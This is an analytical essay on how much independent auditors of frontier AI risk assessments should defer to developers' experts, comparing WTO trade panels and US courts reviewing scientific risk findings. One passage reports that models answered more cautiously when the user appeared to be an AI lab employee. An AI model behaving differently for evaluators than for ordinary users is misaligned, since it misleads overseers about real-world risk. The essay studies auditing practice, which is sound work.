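# How far third-party auditors should defer to developers' and governments' frontier AI risk assessments

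## Who assesses frontier AI risk, who audits the assessment, and what deference means

A frontier AI risk assessment is a documented argument about how likely one of the most capable AI models of its time is to cause certain serious harms, and how bad those harms would be. The companies that train such models (developers) write most of these assessments and publish them in risk reports. Governments also write some. An auditor is a body outside the developer and the government concerned that examines an assessment and reports a conclusion on it. Much of an assessment is the opinion of specialists, such as virologists or security engineers, on questions that no measurement has settled. The auditor can seldom replace these specialists, but an audit that only repeats their conclusions adds nothing. Deference means giving their conclusions weight because they are the ones who reached them, and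 the problem is how much weight to give.

### What a risk assessment contains

Suppose a developer is assessing whether a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer starts with a threat model, an account of who would do the harm, by what steps, and where such a person gets stuck today. In this case, the amateur can find the published papers but fails in the laboratory. The developer then presents capability evidence, which shows that the model answers 95% of a standard set of virology questions correctly. Next, the developer describes its safeguards, mainly a filter that blocks requests about dangerous pathogens. Six virologists read long conversations with the model and judge that the amateur would still fail in the laboratory. The developer concludes that the risk is low and releases the model.

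Real assessments have much the same parts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes a two-stage process. The developer first conducts a capability assessment to determine whether the model crosses a threshold linked to severe harm. If it does, the developer applies mitigations, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision combines a factual estimate, however uncertain, of how much risk remains with a value judgment about whether to tolerate it.

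The virologists would have had less to do if the model had been weaker. If a model gets only 20% of the questions right, that is nearly enough to rule out danger, because a model can't pass on knowledge it lacks (provided the testers tried hard enough to draw it out). At 95% the test is saturated, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that they can no longer rule out danger. They don't establish it either, because answering exam questions is different from coaching a beginner through a failed experiment. The Forum gives a similar example when it suggests that reviewers ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or just general microbiology. Developers can write harder tests, but someone still has to judge what a score implies about real-world risk, and once the standard tests are saturated, the assessment rests mostly on that judgement.

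Test results also may not generalize. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings tested. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes how the non-profit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied the identity it presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user was presented as an AI lab employee. So even after a new test, an expert must judge whether an amateur would get the same cautious answer as the tester.

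### Who audits, and for what

The best-known auditors are small specialist organisations, many of them non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what models can do on their own and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio tests their capabilities in biology. Commercial firms from related fields are also starting to do this work. Schellman comes from cybersecurity assessment, and the consultancy Adelard from the assurance of safety-critical systems. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to embed evaluators from Accenture in its own company. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute also examine developers' models, but they become the party under review when they publish their own risk assessments.

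None of these bodies is entirely independent of the developers. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR reports it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the adoption of Anthropic's AI tools. Evaluators are also scarce. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, counts a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team's in every role. Few teams can have that. An auditor will often know less virology than the virologists whose opinion it is reviewing, which is why the question of deference arises.

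What a developer wants from an outside body varies. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions:

- **Confirmation**: the outsider checks the developer's own assessment, by rerunning tests, by reviewing the methods, or by a "holistic review" of the reasoning from evidence to conclusion.
- **Robustness**: the outsider tests the same safety claim with methods of its own choosing, including attempts to break the safeguards.
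- **Supplementation**: the outsider lends expertise or staff that the developer lacks, and so helps to produce the assessment.

Deference is mainly a problem for confirmation. An outsider doing robustness work brings its own evidence, and one that supplements the developer's team has helped produce the assessment and is badly placed to audit it. But a holistic reviewer works from the developer's argument and has to decide how hard to challenge it. The Forum lists flaws to look for, such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, dismissing contrary findings, and assuming too readily that an adversary is incompetent. It also concedes that results will vary with the reviewer's expertise, and that documents describe safeguards as the developer designed them, which may not be how they run.

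### What the rules ask of an auditor

A standard of review sets how closely a reviewer examines someone else's decision and what defect is enough to reject it. Lawmakers have so far told auditors of frontier AI a good deal about independence and competence, but very little about which standard of review to apply.

Illinois has gone furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks, describe any material deviations,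 and assess internal controls. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI probably has none, since Krywko found no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

On a narrow reading, then, an Illinois auditor could report that the developer convened its six virologists, as promised in its framework, and published a summary of their findings, without saying whether the findings were sound. Two passages in the Act support a broader reading. Under the first, another law can substitute for the Illinois one only if it requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", on terms at least equivalent to those in Illinois. The drafters seem to have believed they had already required such audits. The second, in the section under audit, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk,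 except for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". An auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to ask whether the statement "the risk is low" was at least reasonable. That comes close to a standard of review, although the drafters wrote it as a defence for developers, not as an instruction to auditors.

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's main statute is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes its logic: developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state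 registry of auditors, CIO Dive reports. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risk (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The audits defined in SB 813 cover the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. Developers don't have to commission these audits, and each organisation applying for designation proposes its own metrics and methods.

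California came closer to writing a standard. An earlier draft of its law, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a new state commission publish standards for auditors' assessments, some for minimum legal compliance and some for advanced safety. Amendments of August 24 removed both kinds of standards, which the industry group BSA welcomed. The agency must still convene working groups to identify standards, so one may still emerge. A still older draft, whose digest appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts largely defer to certification by giving a developer sued over harm from a certified model a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but not conclusive.

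Schwab complains in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they use third parties and leaves the rest to them. Schwab also distinguishes a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from an adequacy assessment, which checks whether that framework could manage the risks. The Illinois text blurs this distinction. Schwab thinks adequacy matters more but admits that no authoritative standard for it exists.

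In the European Union, developers can choose to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. NPR reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them. That recommendation does not settle what the evaluators should give an opinion on.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. The auditor clause, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to an outside assessment of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended. If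 a developer designed its filter to block 80% of requests about dangerous pathogens, and it blocks 80%, the filter is operating as intended whether or not 80% is enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors (her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a stake in the answer).

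The American texts mostly direct auditors to check compliance and controls. The Frontier Model Forum describes how to review the reasoning behind a risk conclusion, but it excludes regulatory compliance and covers only practices its members use or are considering. So an auditor deciding how hard to question the six virologists will have to choose a standard and state it.

### What deference is, and what it is not

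Deferring to an assessor means giving a conclusion extra weight because of who reached it, on top of the weight of the reasons and evidence the auditor has checked. One way to measure deference is to ask how much less confident the auditor would be if the same assessment were unsigned. Deference can be reasonable. If virologists have often been right about what beginners can do in a laboratory, their record is a reason to believe them on points they can't fully explain.

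An auditor who reruns the virology test, gets 94%, and accepts the developer's 95% has not deferred to anyone, because the auditor would have accepted the same evidence from any source. An auditor who simply took the developer's word could also write "we agree with the developer", so a reader can't tell the two cases apart unless the auditor says what it checked.

Deference also differs from trusting a claim because the auditor lacked the access to check it. Deference needs a reason to believe the claim, such as the assessor's competence, record, or lack of a stake in the answer, and limited access only explains why the auditor didn't check. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release and that it ended up with four. Under the voluntary AEF-1 standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio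 narrowed the scope of its assessment, and an auditor that can't check a claim and has no reason to believe it should likewise limit what it draws conclusions about.

Some choices belong to someone other than the auditor. The Illinois Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. An auditor who thinks 50 is too high can still apply that number because the legislators had the authority to choose it, without assuming that they know more. A developer's choice of acceptable risk is similar but more open to dispute, because the developer is choosing how much risk other people will bear. The auditor can at least report who made the choice and whether the developer kept to it. The auditor should also watch for such choices inside expert opinions. When a virologist writes that the risk is "low enough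 to release", "low" may be a judgment about virology, but "enough to release" is a choice about how much risk to accept.

### From de novo review to acceptance on trust

How much an auditor defers depends on the standard of review it applies, and these standards form a scale. The virologists' judgement that an amateur would still fail in the lab can illustrate the main points on that scale.

In **de novo review**, the auditor decides the question afresh and gives the first decision no weight. It recruits its own virologists, has them question the model, perhaps pays for a trial with real beginners, and reaches its own view. It may find the six virologists' reasons useful, but it doesn't count their conclusion as evidence.

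In a **reasonableness review**, the auditor asks whether the conclusion is soundly reasoned and supported, not whether it would have reached the same one. (The accounting term "reasonable assurance" instead describes how much checking supports an opinion.) The auditor checks that the six are competent in the relevant laboratory work, that they saw full conversations rather than a selection, that they addressed the evidence against their conclusion, and that "low" follows from what they wrote. If so, the auditor accepts the conclusion.

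In **acceptance on trust** the auditor confirms that six virologists gave this opinion, and carries it into its own report as a finding.

The three approaches lead to different results when something goes wrong. Suppose the auditor's own adviser reads the same conversations and calls the risk moderate. Under de novo review, the auditor may well replace "low" with "moderate". Under reasonableness review, it lets "low" stand if the reasons are good, and can record that another competent reader differed. An auditor that accepts on trust would not have consulted an adviser. Now suppose instead that two of the six dissented and the developer left this out. A de novo reviewer might reach the right answer without learning of the omission. A reasonableness reviewer who asks for the individual opinions will find it, and has grounds to reject the conclusion as it stands even if the risk is in fact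 low. An auditor that accepts on trust passes the omission on to the public with its own endorsement.

More scrutiny is therefore not better in every respect. De novo review replaces one group's judgement with another's, which helps only if the second group is at least as good, and that is far from certain in a field this small. Reasonableness review can miss a mistake that all the assessors share. If all six virologists are wrong about what beginners can do but argue carefully from that belief, the auditor may find nothing to object to.

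## How trade tribunals review a government's scientific risk assessment

Trade tribunals have worked for almost thirty years on a problem much like the auditor's. When a government blocks a food import because its scientists think the food is dangerous, the exporting country may suspect protectionism and complain. A panel of three, usually trade lawyers or diplomats, then has to decide whether the science supports the restriction. The panellists can't redo the toxicology, but if they accept whatever the government's scientists conclude, any country can block imports by appointing scientists who will call them dangerous. The World Trade Organization (WTO) developed its approach case by case, and the result is close to reasonableness review. Panels give a government wide latitude in choosing which scientists to believe, but they strictly examine how it gets from the science to its conclusion.

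### What the treaty requires

The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) governs trade restrictions that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and diseases. It separates a choice of values from a question of fact. Each state sets its own level of protection, which is the acceptable level of risk under another name, and may choose a stricter level than the international standard. Australia, for example, aims to reduce the risk from imported pests "to a very low level, but not to zero". A trading partner can't demand that Australia tolerate more. It can demand that the restriction rest on science, under three provisions:

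- **Article 2.2**: a state may restrict trade only as far as protection requires, must follow scientific principles, and may not keep a measure in place "without sufficient scientific evidence".
- **Article 5.1**: the state must base the measure on a risk assessment, "as appropriate to the circumstances".
- **Article 5.7**: where the evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment, the state may act provisionally while it looks for more.

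A pest assessment has to cover how likely the pest is to enter the country, establish itself and spread, and what damage would follow. An assessment of residues in food has to evaluate their potential to harm health. The assessor doesn't have to show that the risk exceeds some minimum, but the fact that science can never prove a substance harmless doesn't by itself count as a risk.

The WTO's general rules for disputes give little guidance on the standard of review beyond requiring a panel to make "an objective assessment of the matter". The Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of law until it lost its quorum in December 2019, had to work out what that requirement meant for contested science.

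### Neither a fresh decision nor total deference

In the first case, *EC–Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a ban by the European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The Europeans argued that WTO panels should apply a deferential "reasonableness" standard to complicated factual questions such as risks to health. The Appellate Body rejected that standard, but it also said that panels should not decide scientific questions afresh, because they are badly equipped to do so. It repeated in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) that the standard is neither de novo review nor "total deference".

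The Europeans wanted a "reasonableness" standard that was weaker than reasonableness review in the sense used so far. Under it, a tribunal would uphold a ban that had any reasonable scientific basis.

*EC–Hormones* allows a government to act on a divergent or minority view if it comes from qualified and respected sources. The European Communities still lost the case, because their studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer but did not address the residues left in meat when farmers use the hormones to promote growth. The Appellate Body considered such studies relevant but not specific enough.

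The Appellate Body made the same point in *Japan–Apples* (2003), observing that a "risk of cancer" means little unless the cause is named, as in "risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes". Japan had restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight. The commentary *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* explains that infected fruit exudes a bacterial ooze, which wind, rain, insects or birds carry to open flowers. Japan had assessed the risk from various possible carriers together, rather than the risk from apples specifically. It also asked for some latitude in how it weighed the evidence. The Appellate Body again declined to defer to findings simply because a national authority had made them, and Japan lost.

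### The test in *Continued Suspension*

After losing in 1998, the Europeans commissioned 17 studies, and a scientific committee of the European Commission wrote three opinions between 1999 and 2002. Based on this work, a 2003 directive permanently banned meat from cattle treated with one of the hormones, oestradiol-17β, and provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five. The United States and Canada thought the new ban was no better justified than the old one and continued their trade retaliation, so the Europeans brought a case against them. A panel consulted six scientists and found the new ban unjustified too.

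The Appellate Body reversed the panel on oestradiol, and used paragraphs 590 to 592 of its report to explain how a panel ought to proceed. A panel does not determine whether the government's assessment is correct. It determines whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support it. In practice this takes four steps:

1. **Find the scientific basis.** The panel starts from the government's own assessment and identifies the studies and opinions behind the measure.
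2. **Check the source.** The science must come from a respected and qualified source and be rigorous enough to count as legitimate by the standards of its field. It need not be the majority view.
3. **Check the reasoning.** The reasoning must be objective and coherent, which means that the particular conclusions find sufficient support in the evidence cited for them.
4. **Check the measure.** The results of the assessment must "sufficiently warrant" the restriction.

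The panel's experts may help with every one of these steps, but with nothing else. The panel may not ask them whether they would have done the assessment the same way or reached the same conclusion.

The hormones panel wrongly started with the opinions of its six experts instead of the European evidence. It summarised their answers at length, then sided with the majority or with whichever opinion seemed most specific and best argued. It hardly discussed the studies on which the Europeans had relied. One central dispute was whether oestradiol damages DNA in such a way that no dose is safe. Dr Cogliano, one of the experts, told the panel that neither side had demonstrated its position. The Europeans assumed that there was no safe threshold, while the Americans and Canadians assumed that there was one and that meat stayed below it. His testimony does not settle who was right, but it is evidence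 that the European position was scientifically respectable. The panel quoted Cogliano but did not explain why his view made no difference to its conclusion.

It treated Dr Guttenplan's evidence in much the same way. He thought the Europeans had thoroughly identified the potential for harm, and that this potential seemed reasonable, but that there was only weak evidence that harm would actually occur.

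Guttenplan and two other experts also agreed that the cancer risk from the residues was not appreciable, and the panel reported the experts' view that it was too small to calculate. The Appellate Body replied that the size of the risk was not for the panel or its experts to determine. So a government's assessment could in principle pass even if the reviewer's own experts think the risk is trivial. This is easier to accept given that the Europeans had chosen a very high level of protection. Calling a risk "not appreciable", like the virologist's "low enough to release", may involve a choice about how much risk is acceptable, and that choice belonged to the Europeans.

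The Appellate Body ruled neither for nor against the ban on oestradiol, because it considered the panel's analysis too flawed and the facts too contested to complete the analysis itself.

### Experts who had helped write the rival assessment

Two of the panel's six experts, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, had sat on JECFA, the committee of scientists that assesses food additives and drug residues for two United Nations agencies. JECFA had assessed all six hormones, and its work was the basis for the international standards that the Europeans refused to follow. Boisseau had chaired the committee's 1999 session on three of the hormones, including oestradiol, and Boobis had been one of its two rapporteurs. The panel nevertheless asked both men to evaluate the European assessment, which was in large part an attack on JECFA's approach and data.

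The panel had plausible reasons for using experts who had worked on the JECFA assessments. They could explain the assessments, and because JECFA decides by consensus, its reports were not any one member's own work. The panel also reasoned that scientists often review research that contradicts their own, so doubting these experts' objectivity would mean doubting peer review. Canada also worried that if earlier involvement disqualified people, too few competent experts would remain.

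The Appellate Body accepted that both men were highly qualified and that experts naturally hold views, even strong ones, but it still found their appointment improper. A committee member can be expected to identify with the committee's conclusions, particularly if he chaired it or drafted its report. In the transcript, Boisseau repeatedly measured the European work against JECFA's conclusions and acceptable daily intakes when asked to assess it. When asked whether there had been enough evidence to assess the other five hormones, Boobis answered that in JECFA's view there had been. This is a problem even if both men acted in good faith, because the panel was supposed to find out whether European science could support European conclusions, and they were comparing that science with a rival assessment they had helped to produce.

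An expert should be excluded if there is an objective basis for thinking that their independence or impartiality is likely to be affected, or for justifiable doubts about it. The Appellate Body applied this test fairly narrowly. It found Boobis and Boisseau disqualified because they had taken part in the assessments at the centre of the dispute. It did not object to Boobis's links with pharmaceutical companies, since the Europeans had no evidence connecting those companies with the hormones or with other makers of veterinary drugs. Nor did it object to Boisseau's statement to the French Senate that three of the hormones were safe, which concerned medical treatment of animals.

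In his disclosure, Boisseau wrote that he had no conflict of interest because he was a former civil servant. The Appellate Body said that an expert should disclose the facts and leave the panel to decide whether there is a conflict. Boisseau's curriculum vitae supplied those facts, so his disclosure was barely sufficient.

The Appellate Body sympathised with the panel over the shortage of experts but did not accept it as an excuse. It left open whether the panel could have asked Boisseau and Boobis only to explain JECFA's work. That may be the sensible way to use such experts in a small field, but a panel would have to keep its questions narrow, which this panel did not do.

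### Acting before the evidence is sufficient

Under Article 5.7, a government may adopt a provisional measure if it has some evidence of a risk but not enough scientific evidence to assess it. The government must base the measure on the pertinent information that is available, seek the further information needed for a more objective assessment, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

Most of the argument has been about the word "insufficient". In *Japan–Apples* the Appellate Body defined evidence as insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, whether in numbers or in words. The evidence must have a gap that prevents a sufficiently objective conclusion. Disagreement among scientists isn't enough, because a government can often carry out an assessment that follows one side. Nor is it enough that more research would be useful, since it always would be. But a single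 qualified and respected view can reveal a gap if it undermines the connection between the existing evidence and the conclusions drawn from it.

In the hormones case, the panel thought that where an international standard already existed, a government needed a "critical mass" of new evidence before it could call the old evidence insufficient. The United States defended this requirement, noting that scientists had studied the five hormones for decades and that the Europeans had earlier claimed to have enough evidence for an assessment. The Europeans answered that one good study might be enough to cast doubt on an old conclusion. The Appellate Body said that small advances don't make old evidence insufficient, and that a scientific revolution does but is too rare to be the requirement. Between the two, a government may act provisionally when new evidence casts doubt on whether the old body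 of evidence still permits an objective assessment. An earlier international assessment counts as evidence that an assessment is possible, but a government may rebut that evidence.

The exemption under this provision is temporary. A government that relies on it should be able to say what information is missing and how it plans to obtain it, though it need not promise results. The Appellate Body allows more leeway in an emergency and accepts that responsible governments act prudently where people might die. Even a provisional measure, however, is unwarranted without pertinent information that points to a risk.

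### Australia's apples and the plea for deference

Expert judgement became the main issue in the WTO case *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand* (2010). Australia had banned New Zealand apples in 1921, after fire blight appeared in Auckland. New Zealand made three unsuccessful requests for access, then a fourth in 1999. The Australian government's biosecurity agency finished its risk analysis in November 2006 and recommended allowing the apples in under conditions, including orchard inspections and disinfection. New Zealand challenged the conditions as unscientific.

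For fire blight, the Australian team divided an apple's journey from orchard to arrival into eight steps, and estimated the chance at each step that the fruit would be carrying the bacterium, pick it up, or lose it. It combined the steps in ten different ways and calculated that 3.9% of imported apples would arrive infested. It then estimated how likely it was that an infested apple would end up near a susceptible plant, that the bacterium would reach the plant, and that the disease would establish itself and spread. A computer program combined these estimates into an annual likelihood of "very low". The team rated the likely damage "high", and used a table to convert the two ratings into "low" risk, one grade above the "very low" risk that Australia accepts.

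If the likelihood had been one grade lower, at "extremely low", the same table would have given a "very low" risk, and Australia could not have justified any of its fire blight measures. The result therefore depended heavily on the team's intermediate estimates, many of which were expert judgements.

The panel found many of these estimates exaggerated or unsupported. On appeal, Australia argued that the panel should have deferred to them. It said that where the science was uncertain, an expert's intermediate judgement need only fall within the range that the scientific community could consider legitimate, and that the stricter requirement of objective and coherent reasoning should apply only to the final conclusion.

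This was a clever argument, because the Appellate Body had itself used the language of legitimate science two years earlier. But it had been describing the evidence a government relies on, and it now distinguished that evidence from the assessors' reasoning about it. The published studies of fire blight were evidence. The Australian team was reasoning when it used those studies to assign a probability to an importation step, and calling this "expert judgement" did not turn it into evidence, so a panel could check it like any other reasoning.

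The panel also could not have reviewed only the final conclusion, because the Australian team gave no separate argument for it. The team derived its overall result by combining its estimates, so a panel barred from examining those estimates would have had almost nothing to review.

Australia also thought the panel had demanded too much documentation. It argued that an assessor had to identify where it used expert judgement and what uncertainty made this necessary, but not how it reached a particular judgement. The Appellate Body disagreed on the last point and found that the team should have explained its judgements. The team had reviewed the literature on each factor at length and then stated a number, with little explanation of how it got from one to the other. It had also sometimes relied on judgement where scientific evidence existed, without saying why it didn't use that evidence. The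 international guidelines that Australia cited in its defence call for documentation of the whole process, so that the sources and rationale are clear if a dispute arises.

The phrase "as appropriate to the circumstances" did not help Australia either. It allows for methodological difficulties, but uncertainty doesn't excuse an assessor from using the available evidence. Australia had also chosen to use numerical probabilities, which suggested some confidence in the science, so it was awkward to claim afterwards that the science was too uncertain for anyone to examine how it had reached those numbers.

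### A "negligible" chance, multiplied by millions

The clearest fault was in how the Australian team assigned probabilities. It defined a "negligible" event as one that "would almost certainly not occur" and gave such events a probability between zero and one in a million, treating every value in that range as equally likely (a uniform distribution). It used this range for one of the importation steps and for the chance that the bacterium would pass from a single infested apple to a susceptible plant.

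A simplified calculation shows what this does. The team thought 150 million apples a year the most likely volume of imports. If 3.9% are infested, that makes 5.85 million infested apples. The average of a uniform distribution from zero to one in a million is half of one in a million, so the expected number of transfers is

5,850,000 × 0.0000005 ≈ 2.9 a year.

On this calculation, an event that almost certainly won't happen to any one apple happens about three times a year, because there are millions of apples. But that figure depends on where in the range the true probability lies. If it is one in a billion, the same apples produce one transfer in about 170 years. These figures aren't forecasts of outbreaks, and the team's own calculation also accounted for whether the apple ends up near a susceptible plant and whether the disease then takes hold.

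The team used a uniform distribution only when it had too little information to pick a most likely value, but using one still implies a view about which values are likely. Nine tenths of the range from zero to one in a million lies above one in ten million, so an assessor who spreads the probability evenly over that range is in effect 90% confident that the chance is greater than one in ten million. An assessor could think the event will almost certainly not happen without believing that.

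The panel found that the uniform distribution tended to overestimate the probability of negligible events. It suggested a triangular distribution with the same limits but with zero as the most likely value. Powell (2013), in *How to model a negligible probability under the WTO sanitary and phytosanitary agreement*, pointed out that this lowers the average only from 0.5 to 0.33 in a million, so if the triangular distribution is the right correction, the bias was modest. Powell also calculated that the triangular distribution still puts 81% of the probability above one in ten million.

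Dr Sgrillo, one of the panel's experts, raised a more drastic remedy, a log-uniform distribution. This gives equal weight to each order of magnitude, so that a value between one in a billion and one in a hundred million is as likely as one between one in ten million and one in a million. The trouble is that it can't start at zero. Someone has to choose a lowest possible value, and the answer depends on the choice. With the same 5.85 million infested apples, the alternatives compare as follows:

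| Distribution, up to one in a million | Average chance per infested apple | Expected transfers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from zero (Australia) | 0.50 in a million | 2.9 |
| Triangular, peak at zero (the panel) | 0.33 in a million | 2.0 |
| Log-uniform from one in ten billion | 0.11 in a million | 0.6 |
| Log-uniform from one in ten million billion | 0.04 in a million | 0.3 |

The maximum probability assigned to negligible events matters at least as much as the shape of the distribution. According to Third World Network, New Zealand complained that the method set this maximum too high, used a uniform distribution, and overestimated the volume of trade. If the maximum is one in a hundred million, the first two figures in the table fall a hundredfold. The panel faulted both the range and the distribution within it.

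The choice of distribution alone probably would not have invalidated the assessment, if Powell is right about the size of its effect. Australia's "very low" category ran from 0.1% to 5%, so cutting one component by a third would have changed the grade only if the result was already near the lower boundary. Australia made a similar, more general argument that the panel should have asked whether each fault was serious enough to destroy reasonable confidence in the whole assessment.

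The Appellate Body held that several faults can together invalidate a risk assessment, and that a panel need not show that each would do so alone. For fire blight, the panel had found the estimates for four of the eight importation steps unsupported, had doubts about exposure, establishment and spread, and thought Australia's team had overestimated the damage. New Zealand had not proved its case on every importation step, and the panel did not reject Australia's estimates for two of them.

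The analysis of a second pest, the apple leafcurling midge, failed in a similar way. The midge is a fly that has only a few days as an adult to find a mate. Adults emerge over a long period, so two from imported fruit may easily fail to meet. The panel found that the team had not properly considered this, the parasites that kill midges in their cocoons, or whether the Australian climate would suit the midge. Any one omission might have been forgivable, but all three factors affected the likelihood of an invasion.

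Australia had until 17 August 2011 to comply, as MFAT's *Australia apples dispute*, an account by New Zealand's foreign ministry, records.

### Avocados and corn

Later panels have still required a risk assessment that addresses the risk in question. In *Costa Rica–Avocados* (2022), Mexico challenged Costa Rica's restrictions on fresh Mexican avocados, which were meant to keep out a pathogen called avocado sunblotch viroid. Costa Rica feared that people would spread it by planting the stones of fruit sold for eating. The panel ruled that Costa Rica had not based its restrictions on a proper risk assessment.

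Two years later Mexico was defending a measure of its own. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has a chapter on food safety and plant health, with duties similar to those at the WTO. In December 2024 a USMCA panel ruled on a Mexican decree that banned genetically engineered corn in tortillas and dough and ordered its gradual replacement in other food and in animal feed. Mexico cited many studies on possible harm to consumers and to native corn, but the panel held that it had not carried out a risk assessment that met the agreement's requirements. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico pursue them through an assessment that did. Its reasoning was close to that of the 1998 ruling in the European case. Studies that point to a danger are material for a risk assessment, which must still connect them to the food people eat.

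### Is the review too intrusive?

Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, argued in *Food Fears* (2004) that WTO panels should largely refrain from reviewing a government's scientific assessment. In his view, governments should decide how much risk to accept and how much evidence to require before acting, because they answer to their own people and trade panels lack the expertise and democratic standing to second-guess them. He thought panels should instead check that governments are open about their actions and do not discriminate against foreign goods.

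Guzman wrote before *Continued Suspension*, which answered part of the objection by forbidding panels to choose the best science. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* also finds the Appellate Body's approach generally compatible with the treaty's text, which explicitly requires scientific evidence. And the first European ban would have passed a check on openness alone, because Europe was open about the studies it used, even though they didn't address the residues in meat.

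I find the objection harder to dismiss when I consider how panels apply the test. In principle, a panel only asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But to find that Australia had exaggerated the infestation at a particular step, the panel had to judge roughly what the evidence did support, which required its own experts. This is close to redoing the assessment. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation* also concedes that some WTO requirements seem to intrude on a state's right to choose its level of protection, including strict specificity where the risk is low and the treatment of negligible risks.

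Jacqueline Peel, an Australian legal scholar, criticized the Appellate Body in 2012 for lacking a clear rationale for how closely panels should examine a risk assessment. She would vary the standard with the kind of uncertainty. *Australia–Apples* provides part of a rationale: panels are poorly placed to do scientific research, but they can follow an argument and see whether it has a gap. That explains why they should defer more on the quality of the science than on the reasoning built on it, but not why the reasoning should face the same scrutiny whether the evidence is abundant or almost absent.

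Schropp (2012) develops this last point, and thinks outside reviewers should leave alone the subjective trade-offs in some decisions made under uncertainty. The ceiling of one in a million might be an example. With no data to fix it, a cautious assessor would pick a higher number than a bold one, and neither would be making a scientific mistake. But Australia had already expressed its caution by accepting only "very low" risk, so its assessors applied caution twice when they also leaned towards high estimates. Because they did not explain their estimates, readers could not tell how much of a "low" rating reflected the risk from the apples and how much reflected the assessors' caution.

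## How courts review the scientific judgements of regulators

Trade panels examine a government's science in disputes with another government that wants to export to it. In most judicial review of science, a company or a campaign group asks a court to overturn a regulator's decision that a product is dangerous or that a project may go ahead. Judges know no more about the science than trade panellists do, and they have settled on a similar compromise. They leave scientific judgements to the regulator and check how it reasoned from them. The American cases show how much a regulator has to explain before judges will defer to it. A European ruling of August 2025 shows how hard it is to check a regulator's reasoning without also judging the science.

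### Predictions that nobody can test

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The wording is vague, and the Supreme Court has deferred to agencies more on some kinds of decision than on others.

Judicial deference was at its most generous in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), a U.S. Supreme Court case about nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had adopted a rule containing a table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of reactor fuel, so that the boards licensing individual power plants could use its figures without reopening the subject each time. One entry assumed that waste would never leak from a permanent repository once it was sealed, although nobody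 had yet built such a repository. A court of appeals struck down the rule because it kept the boards from weighing this uncertainty when they licensed a plant. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by eight votes to none.

Justice O'Connor gave three reasons. First, the assumption had a limited purpose, since the Commission was studying waste disposal in separate programmes. Second, it was only one figure in a table that tended, overall, to overstate the risk. The Commission had assumed, for instance, that all the volatile material in the fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. The third and best-known reason was that the Commission was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing such a determination "must generally be at its most deferential" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources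 Defense Council, Inc*).

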